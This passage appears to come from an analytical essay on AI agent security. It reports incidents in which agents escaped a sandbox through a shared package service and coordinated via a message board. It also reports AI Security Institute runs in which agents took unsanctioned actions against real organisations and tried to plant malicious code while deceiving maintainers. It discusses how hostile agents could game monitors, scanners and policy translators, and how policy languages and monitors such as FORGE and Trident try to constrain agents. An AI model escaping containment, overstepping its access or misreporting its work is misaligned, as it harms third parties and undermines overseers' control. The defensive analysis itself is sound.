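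*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the implementation was at fault, not the principles, and adds that owners can steadily improve explicit policies. Narrowing what the rules permit can't undo an earlier prohibition if their meaning and enforcement stay the same, whereas retraining a model might.

The message board fits neither account very well, because the fault lay in the design, which gave supposedly separate runs a common place to write. METR found that agents could post to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. They didn't have to bypass any safeguards, so their capability doesn't explain the messages, and the service might have carried them even if it had no programming errors.

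The way the agents reached the internet gives the objection more support. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents still found previously unknown flaws in the package service and combined them. But those flaws were so serious because the service accepted requests from the agents and had its own internet connection. By the standard of Anderson's panel, the service was part of the security machinery and should have been small enough to analyse completely, which few general-purpose package services are.

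One weakness of the reply is that someone can blame the implementation after any escape. A fairer test is whether a person applying the principles beforehand would have objected to the design. In this case they probably would have, since a diagram of the system would have shown many isolated runs connected to one writable service with internet access. An escape through a small, carefully verified barrier with no such bypass would be much stronger evidence for the objection.

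The incident is therefore evidence against containment that depends on large, general-purpose services, but not against containment in general. It is also no evidence that anyone can build a barrier that would hold. In its technical report, OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. It is adding sandboxes based on virtual machines, two independent layers of network isolation and regular test attacks by its own models. Independent layers are a sensible response, as long as agents can't share their progress against each layer.

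### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task. The company found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the same harness and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's request) as OpenAI's products. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary and describes the setup as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

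The result suggests that the July evaluations, which used much simpler prompts, overstate how often ordinary customers' agents would behave this way. It is also a good reason to use the production setup in internal work wherever possible, since its instructions and ordinary software reduced the behavior a hundredfold.

However, this reduction doesn't measure containment, because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate and nobody outside the company can calculate the remaining one. Suppose the share of runs that include an attack falls from one in 20 to one in 2,000. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of attacks falls from 500 to 5, but the chance of at least one is still more than 99 per cent. If the runs share a writable service, one successful attack may lead to more, because the agent can use the service to tell the others how to do it.

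Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. OpenAI's finding concerns only the likelihood. An agent that ignores the system prompt still has the same access and can do the same damage. The test also measured what these models tend to do when stuck on a difficult task, which is different from what they would do with a backdoor or under instructions from an attacker who had studied the prompt.

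OpenAI's claim about monitoring has similar limits. The company says the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system wasn't running on these evaluations, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. The agents in July also mostly wrote down their plans, which a hostile agent would have good reason to avoid.

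## Where the policy comes from, and harm done within its limits

Suppose the developer has a flawless monitor, keeps every credential in a vault and never lets two agents share a writable service. The developer then tells the agent, "Fix the failing build, but leave the tests alone." The monitor can't apply that instruction because it applies only formal rules. If those rules differ from what the developer meant, the monitor will enforce them just as reliably.

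### From a sentence to formal rules

Someone first has to decide which files count as tests and which operations "leave alone" forbids, and then write both decisions in a formal language. Software can then turn the rules into checks. An obvious rule for the build repair is

Path(*e*) ∈ {/tests/*} ⇒ Write ∉ *P*(*e*, Agent).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. The text and the rules must agree on every authorisation decision in every state that the system can reach. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the decision that the text implies about action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the decision that the rules give, then

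*T*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) for every reachable state *s* and every action *a*.

The rule about the test folder fails this standard in both directions.

| What the agent does | What the text implies | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a settings file so that the failing test no longer runs | Forbidden | Allows it |
| Adds a new test for the fault it has just repaired | Probably allowed | Refuses it |
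| Makes the build load its tests from another folder, then edits a file there | Forbidden | Allows it |

The last row shows why agreement must hold in every state. Editing a file in that other folder does not affect the tests at the start of the task, but once the settings have changed, the same edit alters a test.

No program can check mutual entailment directly, because the text is ambiguous in some cases. Two sensible developers could disagree about whether an instruction to leave the tests alone permits adding a new one. If two readings of the text differ on even one action, no set of rules can agree with both. To choose between them, a program would have to interpret ordinary language, which in practice means using a language model, and its verdict would be probabilistic.

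A hostile agent can exploit anything that the rules allow but the text forbids, whereas a needless refusal only makes more work for the developer. A designer who can't make the rules match the text exactly could therefore settle for rules that allow nothing the text forbids, by taking the strictest reading of every ambiguous phrase. Here that would mean protecting the settings file as well as the test folder, and accepting that the agent can't add tests.

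### Grounding, checkability and synthesis

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides what remains into three open problems.

**Grounding** means tying the words of the instruction to things in the system. "The tests" is fairly easy to ground, because the developer can list the files and settings involved. An instruction not to share anything "sensitive" is much harder, because what counts as sensitive depends on context, which formal policy languages can't express. The list of possible actions is also open-ended, because an agent can combine tools in new ways and visit any web address. Asking whether the text and the rules agree makes no sense until someone fixes what the terms refer to.

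**Checkability** is the question of whether restricting the form of the text or the rules could make the comparison reliable. Instead of writing the sentence, the developer could answer three yes-or-no questions: may the agent add tests, may it edit existing ones, and may it change which tests run? The answers give only eight possible policies, so the developer can easily see which one they have chosen.

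*ActGov* (2026) similarly restricts the rules. It describes every action with a finite set of values, lets a model propose rules over those values, and deploys the rules only if a solver finds no case that violates fixed requirements. In *FAVA* (2026), a model turns an ambiguous task into a structured list of permissions, and a solver makes the authorisation decisions. Both designs rely on a model's interpretation before the solver runs, so the solver can prove that the rules meet the formal requirements, but not that they match what the developer meant.

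**Synthesis** means producing the rules, with a limit on how far they depart from the text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a loop in which a model drafts rules in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, and a model-based critic reviews them. On a medical benchmark, the rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-written ones. This is useful progress, but covering more of the text doesn't limit how far the rules disagree with it. Even a limit on the number of disagreements would give little protection, because a hostile agent will look for them.

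The rules also have to change when the task does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. Clearing the context and deriving a new policy is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Keeping the context means changing the policy while the context contains text written by strangers. The developer in the build example would face the same choice after telling the agent, halfway through, to change the failing test if it is wrong. That instruction also lets the agent decide whether the test is wrong.

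*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that policy writers now have to choose between ordinary language, which is unreliable, and formal languages, which they find unusable. It suggests letting them write in ordinary language and then check the compiled rules. This seems the most practical option if the compiled rules are short enough to read.

### FORGE: a policy fixed in advance

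*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that enforces a policy. The paper assumes, but does not guarantee, that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants. FORGE therefore permits any unsafe action that the policy permits.

The policies are in Datalog, a logical language that came from database research. Each rule derives a new fact from known ones:

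Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

Tainted(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *e*′) ∧ Tainted(*e*′).

The first rule blocks an outgoing message if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. The second marks an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages, tool calls and results may have influenced which others, so the second rule can follow a chain of any length, even through several agents. If the rules derive both "deny" and "allow", "deny" wins, and if they derive neither, a default applies. On a finite set of facts, the evaluation always finishes with a single answer. (As with Meta's Rule of Two, a worst-case design would have to drop the condition about untrusted text.)

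The guarantee also requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor and that the facts in the graph be accurate. FORGE intercepts calls inside agent frameworks and two common web libraries, so it would miss a script that writes directly to a network socket. A coding agent would also need a sandbox.

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of top-secret files in 5 attacked runs | 5 | 0 |
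| Unauthorised database requests in 15 runs of a drug-safety system | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody attacked | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The airline agents probably did better because FORGE explains each refusal, which lets an honest agent correct its mistake. On AgentDojo, the rules reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. FIDES's label rules caused a much larger drop, with the same agent completing only 33.2 per cent of tasks.

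For the customer-service tests, Palumbo and colleagues translated long written policies into Datalog, but the two versions are clearly not equivalent. The written policies allow at most one tool call at a time. The Datalog rules omit this limit, and about 34 per cent of the airline agents' turns with tool calls contained more than one, with or without FORGE. This omission was probably harmless. Another rule doesn't tie a customer's confirmation to a particular reservation, so agreeing to one change can count as agreeing to a later, different one, which might cause harm. Since specialists left such gaps in a policy they wrote for a benchmark, ordinary developers should expect to leave some too.

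### Trident: rules written for each task

FORGE's fixed policy can't adapt to a task that nobody foresaw. *Trident* has a model write rules for each task, under a root policy that an administrator wrote beforehand. The model uses the user's request to write a task ceiling, which is the most the agent may do without asking, and a narrower task policy that applies at the start. Some details, such as which supplier to pay, become known only later, so the root policy contains templates for them, such as "one payment to account θ". The monitor fills in θ from the company's supplier records, never from the text of an email. The policy can therefore adapt during the task without anyone writing a new rule in response to something the agent has read.

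*Trident*'s guarantee of **authority confinement** is

Enabled(*P*ₜ) ⊆ *Q*ₜ ⊆ *A*(*P*_root).

Enabled(*P*ₜ) is the set of calls that the task policy allows at step *t*. *Q*ₜ is the set of calls that the rules written so far could allow, including templates not yet in use. *A*(*P*_root) is the set of calls that the root policy allows. A user can approve a single call above the task ceiling or confirm a new rule, but no call outside the root policy is allowed.

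The **bounded influence** guarantee limits what the planner can receive from an attacker's text to β bits through answers chosen from fixed lists and σ bits through signals of success or failure. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

The bound is loose in practice. On *Trident*'s benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. With 24 bits, it is possible to distinguish about 17 million courses of action, and only one of them has to be harmful for a run to cause damage.

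Both guarantees assume that every call passes through the monitor, that each tool correctly declares what it reads and changes, and that the user and the approval screen are trustworthy. Computer-checked proofs cover a formal model of the monitor and some of the Python code, but not the whole implementation. The assumption about tools would be awkward for the build repair, because a command that runs the project's tests can change any file its sandbox permits and so would have to declare them all.

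*Trident*'s benchmark has 45 office, banking and travel tasks, and in nearly all of them the plan depends on the same content that carries the attack. Across four models, 12.9 to 68.1 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence. With *Trident*, 3.4 to 4.8 per cent succeeded if the user approved every request, and none did if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users would fall somewhere in between, and the approval studies give little reason to expect a rate near zero. *Trident* completed 54 to 74 per cent of the attacked tasks, while CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading such content, completed fewer than 10 per cent. The strongest attack designed against *Trident* succeeded in 10.0 per cent of runs when the user approved every request.

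The bit budgets contributed nothing to these results because they were too large to take effect, and the hand-written root policies contributed little. When generic policies replaced the hand-written ones, the success rate of attacks with every request approved rose only from 4.1 to 5.8 per cent. The root policy matters most when the models themselves are hostile, but the tests didn't include that case.

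### Who can change the rules

| Rules | Who writes them | Who can change them during a task | How a hostile agent could influence them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A person, or a model whose translation someone checks | Nobody | By being the translator |
| *Trident*'s root policy | An administrator | Nobody | Not during the task |
| *Trident*'s task rules | A model that sees only trusted inputs | The user, by confirming a model's draft | By being that model, or by persuading the user |

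Both designs keep the running agent away from its own rules. But if the developer uses one model both to write the policy and to do the work, a backdoor could make the model leave out a clause. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a matching rule and vice versa. Another copy of the same model shouldn't do the checking. In *Trident*, the root policy would limit the damage. When people write the whole policy, FORGE has the advantage that nobody can be persuaded to widen it during the task.

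A hostile agent can also influence the facts that the rules depend on. In one FORGE deployment, a rule uses a language model to judge whether a reply reveals private reasons for someone's absence, and a hostile agent could word the reply to mislead that model. *ActGov* is exposed in a subtler way because it uses records of legitimate tasks to find rules that are too strict. An agent that behaved well but kept asking for a permission it didn't need might make that permission look necessary, though the solver would still reject new rules that violated the fixed requirements.

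### Harm that breaks no rule

Now suppose the translation is perfect. The agent repairs the fault, and in the same edit it removes a check on who may issue refunds. It had permission to edit that file, it left the tests alone, and the build passes. An honest repair would satisfy the same rules, so the rules can't block this edit without also blocking honest repairs. The same is true of any hidden flaw in code that the agent may edit.

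The agent's report has the same problem. An agent allowed to write in one comment box can write there that the work is done when it isn't. Palumbo and colleagues excluded AgentDojo attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked. The few remaining successful attacks involved the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check. *Trident* doesn't cover misleading summaries either.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether blocking unsafe individual actions reliably leads to a safe result for the whole task. Blocking can't do that here, because there is no individual action the monitor should have blocked.

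### The AI Security Institute's case

The AISI test with open internet access and some safeguards switched off was a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

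Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which the agent could do more than anyone meant to authorise. He contrasts it with containment failures such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which the agents defeated security controls.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It hadn't told them to use the internet only for that, because such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training, and the network rules didn't impose the limit either. The instructions and the rules agreed, so checking them for mutual entailment would not have revealed that both lacked a restriction the evaluators had intended but not stated.

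In some runs of the exercise, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

The rules could have prohibited much of this harm. AISI is now adding the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations. A rule that let agents fetch files from approved sites but post nothing would probably have stopped most of the 19 actions. It would have to distinguish fetching from posting on the same site, because GitHub, where much of the activity took place, is also an ordinary source of tools.

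### What access rules can still do, and what needs judgement

Access rules can keep a bad edit from spreading. The developer can let the agent submit its repair only to a separate branch of the repository, which the agent can't merge or release. A sabotaged repair then does nothing until someone accepts it, and deleting the branch removes it. This works for files but not for messages to people, which nobody can take back.

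Records that the agent can't alter help people find out what it did. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the records of all 122 runs and found that the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Monitoring designed for the exercise might have detected it sooner, and AISI is now building monitoring of this kind.

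Rules can also require that a judgement take place. Palumbo and colleagues set up a coding agent so that it can't publish its changes until a security scanner has passed every edit:

Deny(*a*) ← IsPush(*a*) ∧ RecentEdit(*e*) ∧ ¬Covered(*e*).

An edit is covered only if a successful scan came after it, so the agent can't scan first and edit later. In the paper's example, the agent adds a search function that would let a visitor tamper with the database. The ordinary tests pass because none of them checks for this. The monitor blocks the change from being published. The agent then runs the scanner, which finds the flaw, and corrects it.

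That works well against an honest mistake, but a hostile agent could keep rewriting the flaw and scanning again until the scanner missed it, since the rule doesn't limit the number of attempts. The published rule is also looser than its description, because it accepts any scanner output that contains the text "PASS". If a failed scan quoted a line of code containing "PASSWORD", the rule would apparently count the scan as successful.

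A reviewer who understands the code should judge whether a change does what the task needs and nothing else. The reviewer should read the change itself, because the agent's description of it may be deceptive. In AISI's case, a human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. AISI doesn't treat this as reassuring, and reports that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, and only narrowly.

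However, reviewing results can't replace the access rules. In 17 runs of the retail customer-service tests without FORGE, agents looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs received full marks because the scoring depended mainly on the final state of the database.

Some claims in an agent's report don't need a reviewer's judgement. The developer can confirm that the tests pass by running them again on a machine the agent can't reach, and the monitor's log shows which files the agent opened. Neither the tests nor the log can confirm a claim that the repair has no side effects.
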